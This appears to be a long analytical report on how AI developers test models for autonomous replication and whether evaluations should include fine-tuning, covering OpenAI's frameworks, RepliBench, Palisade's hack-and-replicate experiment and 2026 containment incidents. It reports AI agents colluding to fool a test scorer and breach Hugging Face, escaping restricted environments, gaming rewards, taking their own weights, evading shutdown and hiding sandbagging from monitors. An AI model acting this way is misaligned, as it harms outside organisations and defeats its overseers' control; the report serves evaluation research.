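OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous abilities into two groups. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement are Tracked Categories. OpenAI measures these for every deployment the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. Autonomous replication and adaptation, long-range autonomy and sandbagging are Research Categories. For these, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements, and to publish summaries where feasible.

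OpenAI makes an ability a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says it leaves replication out because its threat models are not yet mature enough, meaning that it has not settled how replication would cause severe harm. This is different from arguing that the threat model makes fine-tuning unnecessary, because it doesn't address whether fine-tuning would make a test of replication more accurate.

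Under this classification, OpenAI has no threshold for replication that a model must stay below, and it wrote its elicitation rule for tests of the Tracked Categories. It therefore has no stated obligation to run a replication test before each release, or to fine-tune a model for one. The framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's 2023 statement that ARC would need to fine-tune the final GPT-4.

OpenAI still covers some steps of replication indirectly. Its definition counts only replication that uses no abilities from the Tracked Categories. An agent that earns money and rents a server would fit this definition. If it breaks into the server instead, it is using cyber abilities, which OpenAI does measure.

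The framework lists two possible responses to sandbagging. OpenAI can find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried. The second would avoid fine-tuning by assuming that the model is more capable than its score suggests. However, ailabwatch points out that it isn't clear whether or when OpenAI will measure the Research Categories.

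OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, also covers the subject, under loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and as a public summary of its framework under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A model in the highest of its three tiers of ability can work autonomously for long periods, avoid detection, and acquire resources despite active countermeasures. These abilities make up much of what replication requires. But OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement, and its rules for analysing these risks do not mention fine-tuning.

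Both frameworks treat the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. ailabwatch objected to this in the 2025 version, arguing that the whole purpose of such a test is to find an upper bound. It suggested adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of how much better elicitation would raise the score. The governance framework says that OpenAI uses "appropriate safety margins" and that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It doesn't say how large the margin should be for loss of control.

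After its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the Preparedness Framework further. It described closer monitoring, stronger isolation of the computers used for research, and more evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These measures address a model's behaviour and access, and do not change the elicitation rule. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, the company was still using the April 2025 framework to assess its newest model.

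### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

That model was GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, but not the High threshold in AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication has no separate rating because it is not a Tracked Category.

OpenAI says it tried a variety of elicitation methods on Astra, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It mentions fine-tuning only as one of several things that might bring out more capability than its tests did. It does not explain there why fine-tuning is not among the methods it lists. The reason could be the rule in the Preparedness Framework, since Astra's weights are not public, but this is an inference.

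OpenAI used different versions of Astra for different tests. For the biology tests tied to the High threshold, it used a version that could refuse, and counted refusals as successes. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Counting refusals and evasive answers as correct raised the score to 90%, above the threshold of 80%, without any further training. METR corrects for spurious failures in the same way.

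SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, corrected its own scores differently, by leaving out the questions that the model refused. OpenAI's figures correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals on 60 questions. SecureBio's method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both methods put Astra above the threshold, but if a score were closer to it, the choice of method could change the conclusion.

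OpenAI also used a helpful-only version for biology tests tied to the higher, Critical threshold. In one test, the model had to predict how changes to a human protein would affect its function. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. In another, on how well coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. Removing refusals evidently made little difference to these scores. The tests didn't measure how much the model would have gained from training on similar prediction tasks.

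The cybersecurity tests are more relevant to self-exfiltration. One of them, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges in which the model must exploit software inspired by OpenAI's internal systems, including programs that run code and control access to the internet. Astra succeeded at 10, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded at 1. OpenAI notes that its security also relies on further layers of protection around this software.

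Astra had already reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so fine-tuning could not have changed that result. It might have revealed more ability, but OpenAI already had enough evidence to apply its strictest safeguards. Leaving out fine-tuning matters more when a result is below a threshold, as it was for self-improvement, because an ability the tests missed could put the model in a higher category.

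OpenAI also tested how well Astra could hide deliberate underperformance. When it told the model to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told Astra to evade detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

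Astra was following instructions in that experiment, so the result is not evidence that it held back in its other tests. It does show that counting refusals as successes has a limit, because evaluators can easily see and correct for a refusal, but a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. If a model gave such answers, OpenAI's own framework would require either elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate.

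### Stated and likely reasons

The table sets out the rules and practices for misuse and autonomy alongside the reasons that METR and OpenAI give for them.

| Document | Misuse | Autonomy | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's protocol and guidelines (2024) | Covered only where a person sets an autonomous system to work | At least basic fine-tuning; testers may count spurious failures as successes | People may modify the model or find better prompts, and developers may rig it to fail |
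| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Fine-tuning if the weights will be released | No elicitation rule for replication | Misuse tests should match attackers' access; replication's threat models are immature |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Scores are lower bounds, with safety margins | The same, with mostly exploratory tiers | Elicitation techniques keep improving |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Scaffolding and prompting; in biology, also corrections for refusals or a helpful-only version | No separate rating for replication | None given for leaving fine-tuning off the list of methods |

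OpenAI uses the threat model to decide when a misuse test needs fine-tuning, and METR uses it as one reason to fine-tune in autonomy tests. Neither argues in these documents that evaluators can skip fine-tuning for a model acting alone because no human adversary is there to train it.

Cost and speed may be a simpler explanation for the lack of fine-tuning. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was improving its models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Training a special version of each model for each test would slow testing down. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, but outside evaluators may have much less. The UK's AI Security Institute had so little time with Astra that it couldn't complete its agentic tests of how easily the model's behaviour could be monitored, and fine-tuning would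 have taken even longer.

These practical pressures are a plausible reason for leaving out fine-tuning, but OpenAI does not cite them. If OpenAI releases a model's weights, its framework calls for fine-tuning in the misuse tests, because anyone could then train the model. They could also train it to replicate, but because of how OpenAI classifies replication, the framework does not require any test for that. Neither cost nor attackers' access would justify this omission.

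## Replication tests run without fine-tuning, and how much training could add

Whether a tester may skip fine-tuning would matter much less if fine-tuning hardly changed the score. Researchers have run replication tests on several generations of models without first training them on the task, and none of the tests described below included a trained version for comparison. In 2025, however, OpenAI trained an open-weight model for biology and cybersecurity and measured how much it improved. The cybersecurity results are the closer guide to replication, because cybersecurity tasks and replication both involve long sequences of commands on unfamiliar machines.

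### RepliBench

RepliBench tests the steps of replication separately, but the AI Security Institute has published different figures for its size. The text of the announcement gives 65 tasks and seven models, while a caption on the same page gives 86 tasks. The abstract of the institute's conference paper also gives 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, and five models. The better figures are 86 tasks and five models, because the paper is the more formal record and the caption matches its task count.

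The main measure was whether a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored above 50% on this measure in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when only the hardest variants counted. The measure is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). That is reasonable for a script that the model can rerun without penalty, but less reasonable for an identity check, where a company might block an applicant after a few failures.

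Models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as using a cloud company's website, renting a machine of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. They could copy weights out past simple security but struggled with more realistic defences and with setting up a copy that would keep running. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but every model failed the identity check.

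Some of the failures had little to do with skill. The AI Security Institute saw models claim to have finished a task without having done anything, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts of a task that seemed unethical. Others ended their runs early despite instructions not to. Under METR's guidelines, at least some of these failures would count as spurious, and a little fine-tuning might remove them. For the identity check, a better tool would probably help more than training on examples. Models often tried to draw an identity card with a basic graphics library, and the Institute expected newer image generators to improve the results considerably.

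The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later figures for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. These are average success rates over repeated attempts, so they are not comparable with the best-of-ten results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The leading models were still better at getting money and machines than at installing copies and keeping them running.

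Most of that rise presumably came from the developers' own training of each new generation, because the UK AI Security Institute often had no access to fine-tuning. In an appendix on the limits of its testing in general, the Institute says it may be underestimating what models can do, partly for this reason. It also used less computation per attempt than it could have and did not always build scaffolding to suit the task.

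Better scaffolding might also have raised the RepliBench scores. On SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, the best outside scaffolding of late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic design, though the gap later shrank. The RepliBench scores could therefore be too low for several reasons, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of the shortfall fine-tuning would remove.

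### Palisade Research's experiment

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2026) tested the steps in sequence. An agent had to break into another machine, copy a language model and its scaffolding there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The target machines were deliberately vulnerable, each with one easy weakness, no defensive software, and login details stored where a real website would rarely keep them. The agent also had the target's address in advance.

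The Claude and GPT models installed the largest Qwen model in the experiment in place of their own weights.

| Model | Weights copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
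| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the success rates they report, which assumes that the runs a model refused would have gone as well as the others. For Qwen, this is a sensible way to estimate how often an attacker could succeed, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Excluding refusals makes a big difference to the rate for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time.

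Air and colleagues also write that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4, because both succeeded in a third of the runs they did not refuse. The comparison is rough because there were so few runs: the 95% confidence intervals are about 22% to 47% for the Qwen model and 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4. The smaller Qwen model also had less data to copy and used different scaffolding.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four rented machines on three continents. Researchers gave the agent on the first machine one instruction and then left it alone. It broke into the second machine and started a copy there, which did the same to the next, and the third and last copy was running after 2 hours and 41 minutes. Of these tests, this one came closest to replication from start to finish, but the researchers had paid for the machines and made sure that each had a suitable graphics processor.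 Air and colleagues think the main obstacle for current open-weight models is probably finding machines on the open internet that have such a processor and that the models can reach and break into.

They put some work into elicitation. They tried 22 versions of the prompt, and in the Qwen runs they had one agent break in and a second do the copying, so that neither would run out of context. Otherwise they used general-purpose scaffolding. They did not fine-tune any model for replication, though they say that doing so "could plausibly improve success rates".

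Their step-by-step counts allow a rough estimate. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs it did not refuse, but started the second agent in only 15 of them. Nine of those 15 ended with a working copy. If the model had always started the second agent after gaining control, and the extra runs had gone equally well, it would have succeeded in 18 of the 47 runs, or 38% instead of 19%. Fine-tuning on a few examples of starting the second agent might be enough to fix this, and so might a line of code in the scaffolding.

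The Claude models had a different weak point. Opus 4.5 started the software that serves the copied model in 26 of 37 runs, but the copy answered in only 6. Opus 4.6 got the copy to answer in 29 of the 34 runs that reached this stage. If Opus 4.5 had done this last step as reliably as Opus 4.6, its overall success rate would have been about 60% instead of 16%. Setting up a language model server is an ordinary, well-documented technical task, so a tester could easily collect training examples. We don't know whether training would have closed the gap, but the gap was confined to this one step and accounted for most of the difference between the two models.

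### Replication that nobody requested

RepliBench and Palisade's experiment measured what models could do when told to replicate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, looked for replication without that instruction. They ran agents on a cluster, a group of machines managed here by Kubernetes, software that can start and stop copies of a program on command. They tested 21 models in two settings, with ten trials of each.

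In the first setting, the agent provided an online service and had to bring its workload back to a healthy level when too many requests came in. The instructions did not mention copying. Starting more copies of an overloaded service is the normal remedy, so the researchers treated only copies beyond the number required as a sign of danger. Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials. Qwen made more copies than it needed in every trial, 66 in total, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded the number required.

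In the second setting, the agent had instructions to keep a service available, but an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it to save resources. The lasting solution was to set up a separate deployment that the process did not control, which the researchers call an escape. The two models' ranking reversed from the first setting. Claude Sonnet 4 escaped in four trials and made too many copies in nine, while Qwen-2.5-72B did neither in any trial.

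Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure. That is a strong description, given that the agents already had permission to manage the cluster and could add a copy with one standard command. They did not have to find money or machines, or get past any security. The closed models ran on their developers' servers, so a "copy" of Claude was another instance of the service that called it and contained no weights. In the second setting, the agent was instructed to keep its service running, so an extra deployment was at least as much an overenthusiastic way of doing its job as an attempt to survive.

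Some of the finer conclusions rest on too few trials. Zhang and colleagues also ran the first setting with a rule against using cluster resources, then added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed. OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in nine of ten trials without the rule, two with it, and three with both the rule and the threat. They take the last change as evidence that pressure to survive can weaken a model's respect for rules, but the difference is only one trial for replication and two for excess copying. They also write that the Claude models stopped replicating under the rule, but in their results Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial.

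*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results for the second setting. The figures for the models in both papers are almost all identical, so this is the same experiment rather than a second confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most wasteful model, with 90 excess copies in ten trials and only two escapes. Other agents kept adding copies to the deployment that the process was shrinking, even though this could not work.

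The two papers disagree about one model, Qwen3-32B. Zhang and colleagues report excess copying in 70% of trials when the model reasoned before acting and 40% when it did not, while Liu and colleagues report the reverse. Liu and colleagues are probably right, because Zhang and colleagues' rates conflict with their own risk scores. Half of each score depends on how often the model makes excess copies, so a model that did so in 40% of trials could score at most 0.70, yet they give the version without reasoning 0.85. Swapping the two rates makes both scores possible and is consistent with their claim that reasoning reduced the risk.

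Neither paper reports any fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same minimal scaffolding so that differences in behaviour would come from the models. Leaving out fine-tuning was the right choice for a test of what a model does unprompted, because training it to replicate would change the tendency being measured. An earlier experiment described by Air and colleagues gives some evidence of how large that change can be. Researchers fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. This result reflects a change in what the model chose to do and is not a measure of its skill.

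A tester who wants to measure both willingness and ability to replicate therefore needs two versions of the model. The version used to test willingness should be as close as possible to the model in use, while the version used to test ability can have extra training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out everything their models could do, so the models' real skill at replication could be higher than the results suggest. When testing willingness, bringing out a model's full ability matters less than using situations that resemble those it will meet.

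### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

For the gpt-oss study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with machine learning skills, good equipment for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. The researchers trained a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model as this attacker would.

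They call the method malicious fine-tuning, and they used it to stop refusals and to add skill in biology or cybersecurity. To stop refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, stayed about the same.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering and gave it questions from several public and private collections. In early trials, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they used o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, to insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

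Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. The clearest case was a set of written questions on the stages of making a biological threat, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it passed the approximate expert score of 20%. The trained model remained below experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the training targeted that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests, it was about level with o3.

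The researchers attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and using web search. A tester can often do both without training the model on the dangerous subject, because a helpful-only version deals with refusals and many released models can already search the web. Learning more biology seems to have contributed less to the gains.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. They held back professional-level puzzles for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to combine several steps into an attack. The model could use a command line and search the web, except for sites that contained solutions.

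Training raised the score on the professional puzzles by less than the margin of error. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Supervised fine-tuning on a more capable model's successful attempts added at most four percentage points, as did scaffolding that had gpt-oss pick the best of several possible actions.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the small improvement. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so it had no refusals to remove. Web search hardly helped. Even after training, the model did not try to search in 74% of cases, and the results moved it forward in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses: it wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, and gave up too soon on promising approaches. The researchers say the model had already had extensive training for general agentic work, so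 they were not surprised that more training on security puzzles achieved so little.

### An argument from the size of the effect

The study left out AI self-improvement, OpenAI's third Tracked Category, because the researchers judged that gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold and that it was "unlikely that incremental fine-tuning would substantially increase these agentic capabilities".

This claim is about how much training would add, not about the threat model. The study considers attackers who can train the model as they please, because OpenAI was about to publish the weights. The researchers therefore could not have argued that nobody would train it, and they claim instead that training would make little difference. In the notation of the worked example, s(c) would be close to s(no change) for every change c that an attacker could afford.

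An argument of this kind could also justify testing replication without fine-tuning, since replication depends on many of the same agentic skills. Unlike the six premises, it would still hold if a thief took the weights. But it applies equally to misuse tests. If extra training adds little to agentic skill, a tester can also skip it when the worry is a criminal who wants an automated hacker. If it adds a lot, the tester has to rely on the threat model to explain why nobody will do that training.

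The claim also depends on both the size of the gain in self-improvement and the model's distance from the threshold. A small gain matters only if the model is near the threshold, and a model far below it could make a larger gain without reaching it. OpenAI measured neither the gain nor the distance in this study. The cybersecurity result in the same paper is the nearest evidence on the size of the gain.

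METR reviewed the study's methods before OpenAI released gpt-oss, but the review covered only the biology and cybersecurity experiments, so it did not check the reason for leaving out self-improvement. OpenAI limited METR to suggestions that could be carried out within 14 working days, and METR wrote its account under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions during that process, though it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

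METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One of the six was to train the model on biology tasks more like the protocol test, which led to the collection of protocols with inserted errors. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR counted eight. METR judged that OpenAI had addressed five of the urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds for biology but did not say what they were. Outsiders who don't know the thresholds cannot tell how large a gain from training would need to be to matter.

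According to the review, OpenAI's threat model also excluded attackers who build on a model that someone else has already retrained extensively. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The same could happen with replication, because companies have good commercial reasons to train open models to manage servers. Someone who later wanted the model to copy itself would start from their version.

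### How much is left to gain

OpenAI's explanation of its cybersecurity result could also apply to newer models. Developers now train their models heavily to use tools and complete long tasks, and they have more money and data for this than any tester. A model has therefore probably already learned whatever a tester could teach it in a few weeks. If so, the older evidence for fine-tuning would be out of date, including Kinniment and colleagues' "possible example" of a gain from fine-tuning GPT-4, which dates from before models had much of this training.

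The gpt-oss experiment supports this view less firmly than it first appears to, because the researchers trained the model on security puzzles, while most of its failures were in time management, tool use and persistence. Someone with the same budget might have done better by training it on long tasks of many kinds. The researchers also say they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability because their dataset was fairly small and had no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, and because their scaffolding was basic.

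A score of 0% before and after training is also weak evidence that training did nothing. Suppose a task has eight steps, as in Palisade's list of milestones, and a model completes each with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability *p*^8. If training raises *p* by five percentage points, the effect on the total depends heavily on where the model started:

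| Success per step | After training | Whole task before | Whole task after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 85% | 90% | 27% | 43% |
| 90% | 95% | 43% | 66% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often go back and correct a mistake. But they show how the same training could have no visible effect on a weak model and still determine whether a stronger one succeeds. On the cyber ranges, gpt-oss was like the model in the first row. Several of the models Palisade tested were in the middle, where a modest improvement in one or two steps would have raised the final score a lot.

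Opus 4.5 is a useful test of the idea that heavy training leaves little to gain. Success in Palisade's experiment rose from 16% with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, mostly because of better performance on the last step. So a leading model with extensive general training still had a lot to gain, because it had a serious weakness at an ordinary technical task. Palisade's results do not show what removed this weakness, and Anthropic may have used means that no tester could match, such as a much larger training run.

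Models at the top of the scale have little room to improve. Opus 4.6 could gain at most 19 points on this test, and it has already installed a working copy on an unprotected machine. A developer would learn very little from fine-tuning it for the same test. They would learn more from a harder test with proper defences and no address supplied in advance, and the model's score on that test might fall back into the range where training makes a difference.

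Some replication skills may also respond to training better than others. The UK AI Security Institute found that small open models trained specifically for persuasion could rival much larger ones, and that post-training increased persuasiveness more than extra size did. The starting models in that comparison already had general training for conversation. A replicating model could get money by persuading people to give it some, which RepliBench tests. A tester who generalized from the gpt-oss result would underestimate how much training could help with that step.

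A laboratory could measure fairly directly how much training improves replication as a whole, because Palisade has published its test environments and prompts, and anyone can download the Qwen models. It could train Qwen3.6-27B on harmless parts of the job, such as moving large files and getting a model server to respond, and then run the same test on the original and trained versions. In the original experiment, that model obtained the weights in 27 of 48 runs but had a working copy in only 16. Better server skills might have made the other 11 runs succeed. If all 11 had, the success rate would have been 56% instead of 33%. The laboratory would have to keep the trained weights private, as OpenAI did with its versions of gpt-oss.

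## Whether the model that was tested is the model that acts

The effect of extra training matters even if no thief or criminal ever gets near a model, because its developer goes on training it. Premise 3 holds that the model that acts is the model that the tester examined. It can fail in several ordinary ways that involve no attacker:

- The developer is still training the model. A test covers one checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and later checkpoints may be more able.
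- The company uses a version that it never releases, so tests tied to a release don't cover it.
- A customer has fine-tuned the model for a particular job.
- The tester switched off safeguards that the released model has.
- Somebody has since given the model better tools, a longer memory or more time to work.

None of the 2026 incidents described below involved a version fine-tuned by a customer, but such versions are awkward for testers because a developer cannot test every one. A developer that sells fine-tuning can train one copy on agent tasks as far as the service allows and test that copy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that their systems are safe enough, counts fine-tuning as part of development, but it covers the companies that build frontier models and leaves out those that build products on top of them.

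### Four incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack grew out of joint efforts to fool the program that scored the test.

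In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI attributes most of the activity in the breach to an internal research model that it never intended to release. Its first account, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), called this model "pre-release", which suggests it would eventually go through release testing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, but without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The agents took passwords, private data and source code, and gained administrator-level control of some of Hugging Face's machines. Control of someone else's machines is part of what a replicating model needs. OpenAI does not report that the agents copied any model's weights.

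On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three breaches by its own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake, and that the models were running without cyber safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. The models had been told that they were offline and in a simulation. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) identifies them as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

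*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods and put into limited use inside the company. In one case the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the instructions for the task itself required publishing them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published them there. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI paused access to the model because its existing tests had not captured such behaviour.

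On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the block on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, its task was to use clues in a blog post to find information about a person, and its search tool returned nothing useful. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the agent as an internal research model.

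| Incident | Status of the model | Weights copied |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Mainly an internal research model under test; also a commercial model with reduced safeguards | None reported |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Two models that now have outside users and one internal model, all under test without cyber safeguards | None reported |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Unreleased, in limited internal use | None reported |
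| September training run | Internal, still in training | None reported |

These examples are useful evidence about premise 3 because they show which versions of a model get the chance to act, though none is a known case of self-exfiltration or autonomous replication.

### Support for testing models as they are

Neither company had meant to train its models to break out of anything. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, general skills that make a model more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol is the better example because OpenAI says it differs from the commercial version only in its settings and safeguards. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated an attack that another agent had developed and ran its own code on a Hugging Face machine, though its attempts to get wider access failed. A tester would not have needed task-specific fine-tuning to discover that these models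 could attack a real company.

This supports testing models as they are, but only when the test finds the ability. If a model fails to break out, the incidents give no reason to trust the result. A defender of the six-premise argument would want examples of models that failed an ordinary test and then proved harmless when they had a real opportunity, and the incidents can't provide them.

Testing models "as they are" also has to mean testing them in the conditions in which they will act. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents on the message board reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result. The message board was, in effect, a shared memory that the agents added to the system after the test had begun. A tester who examined the same weights one agent at a time would have missed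 what the agents could do together.

The time a model has to work also matters. OpenAI gave some agents a much larger reasoning budget than its products allow, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. Its tests were therefore more demanding in this respect than ordinary use. For the long-horizon model, OpenAI's existing tests were less demanding than ordinary use, because they suited models that worked for shorter periods. OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that a model that improved on these also behaved more safely in use. In this case, more realistic tests solved the problem, and OpenAI did not need to fine-tune the model for them.

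Testers who switch off a model's safeguards deliberately make the test less like ordinary use. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its commercial products cut that rate by more than 99% without changing the weights. The July test is therefore a poor guide to how often the versions customers use misbehave.

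### When the developer is still training the model

The incidents are harder to reconcile with a single test before release. The September model would already have reached the internet by the time of such a test, and the July research model was never going to be released. The July model attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the model, so premise 3 was literally true, because the model that acted was the model being tested. But developers usually test a model before exposing the world to it, and here the exposure happened during the test.

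OpenAI's rules leave some room for the model that acts to differ from the one that was tested. Its governance framework applies to externally deployed models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. The requirements extend to development only at the Critical threshold.

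Training can also change a model's behaviour considerably within one run. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet to finish a task that was impossible without it, and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. They relied partly on information that agents had left for one another, so training was not the only cause. But OpenAI later reviewed the training runs behind the July research model and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one of the runs, attempts to probe systems outside the task had also become more common.

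Some of OpenAI's training tasks had accidentally rewarded these models for behaviour like breaking out. In one task, an agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent found that it could take control of the underlying computer, changed the time that way, and received the reward.

Anthropic tested the effect of such flaws. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating, then put it through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment is better evidence of the model's willingness to act this way than of its skill. Even so, a tester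 who had examined only the earlier version would have badly underestimated the later one's tendency to misbehave.

### Testing during training

Developers can respond to this by testing more often, which is not a new idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies typically provide for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. OpenAI's first framework was more specific. According to the summary in the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would test fine-tuned versions of its models at least every time the effective computing power used in training (adjusted for improvements in method) doubled.

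OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates models and safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment, and that a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. This closes part of the gap, because an internal version now gets its own review. It doesn't settle how often to test within a stage, which matters because both the May events and the September incident happened in the middle of training.

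Testing a model each time its training compute doubles can leave long gaps between tests. If a training run lasts 100 days and uses computing power at a steady rate, the tests might fall on days 25, 50 and 100, with none between the halfway point and the end. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. It concludes that a dangerous change could happen over a threefold increase or less. This favours OpenAI's shorter interval but doesn't show that testing at every doubling is frequent enough.

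The later phases of training are a particular problem because they can change a model a lot while adding little to the total computing power used. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In the 100-day example, a change in behavior like that could begin and end well within the gap between two tests. A final round of training that added 5% to the total computing power would not trigger a new test.

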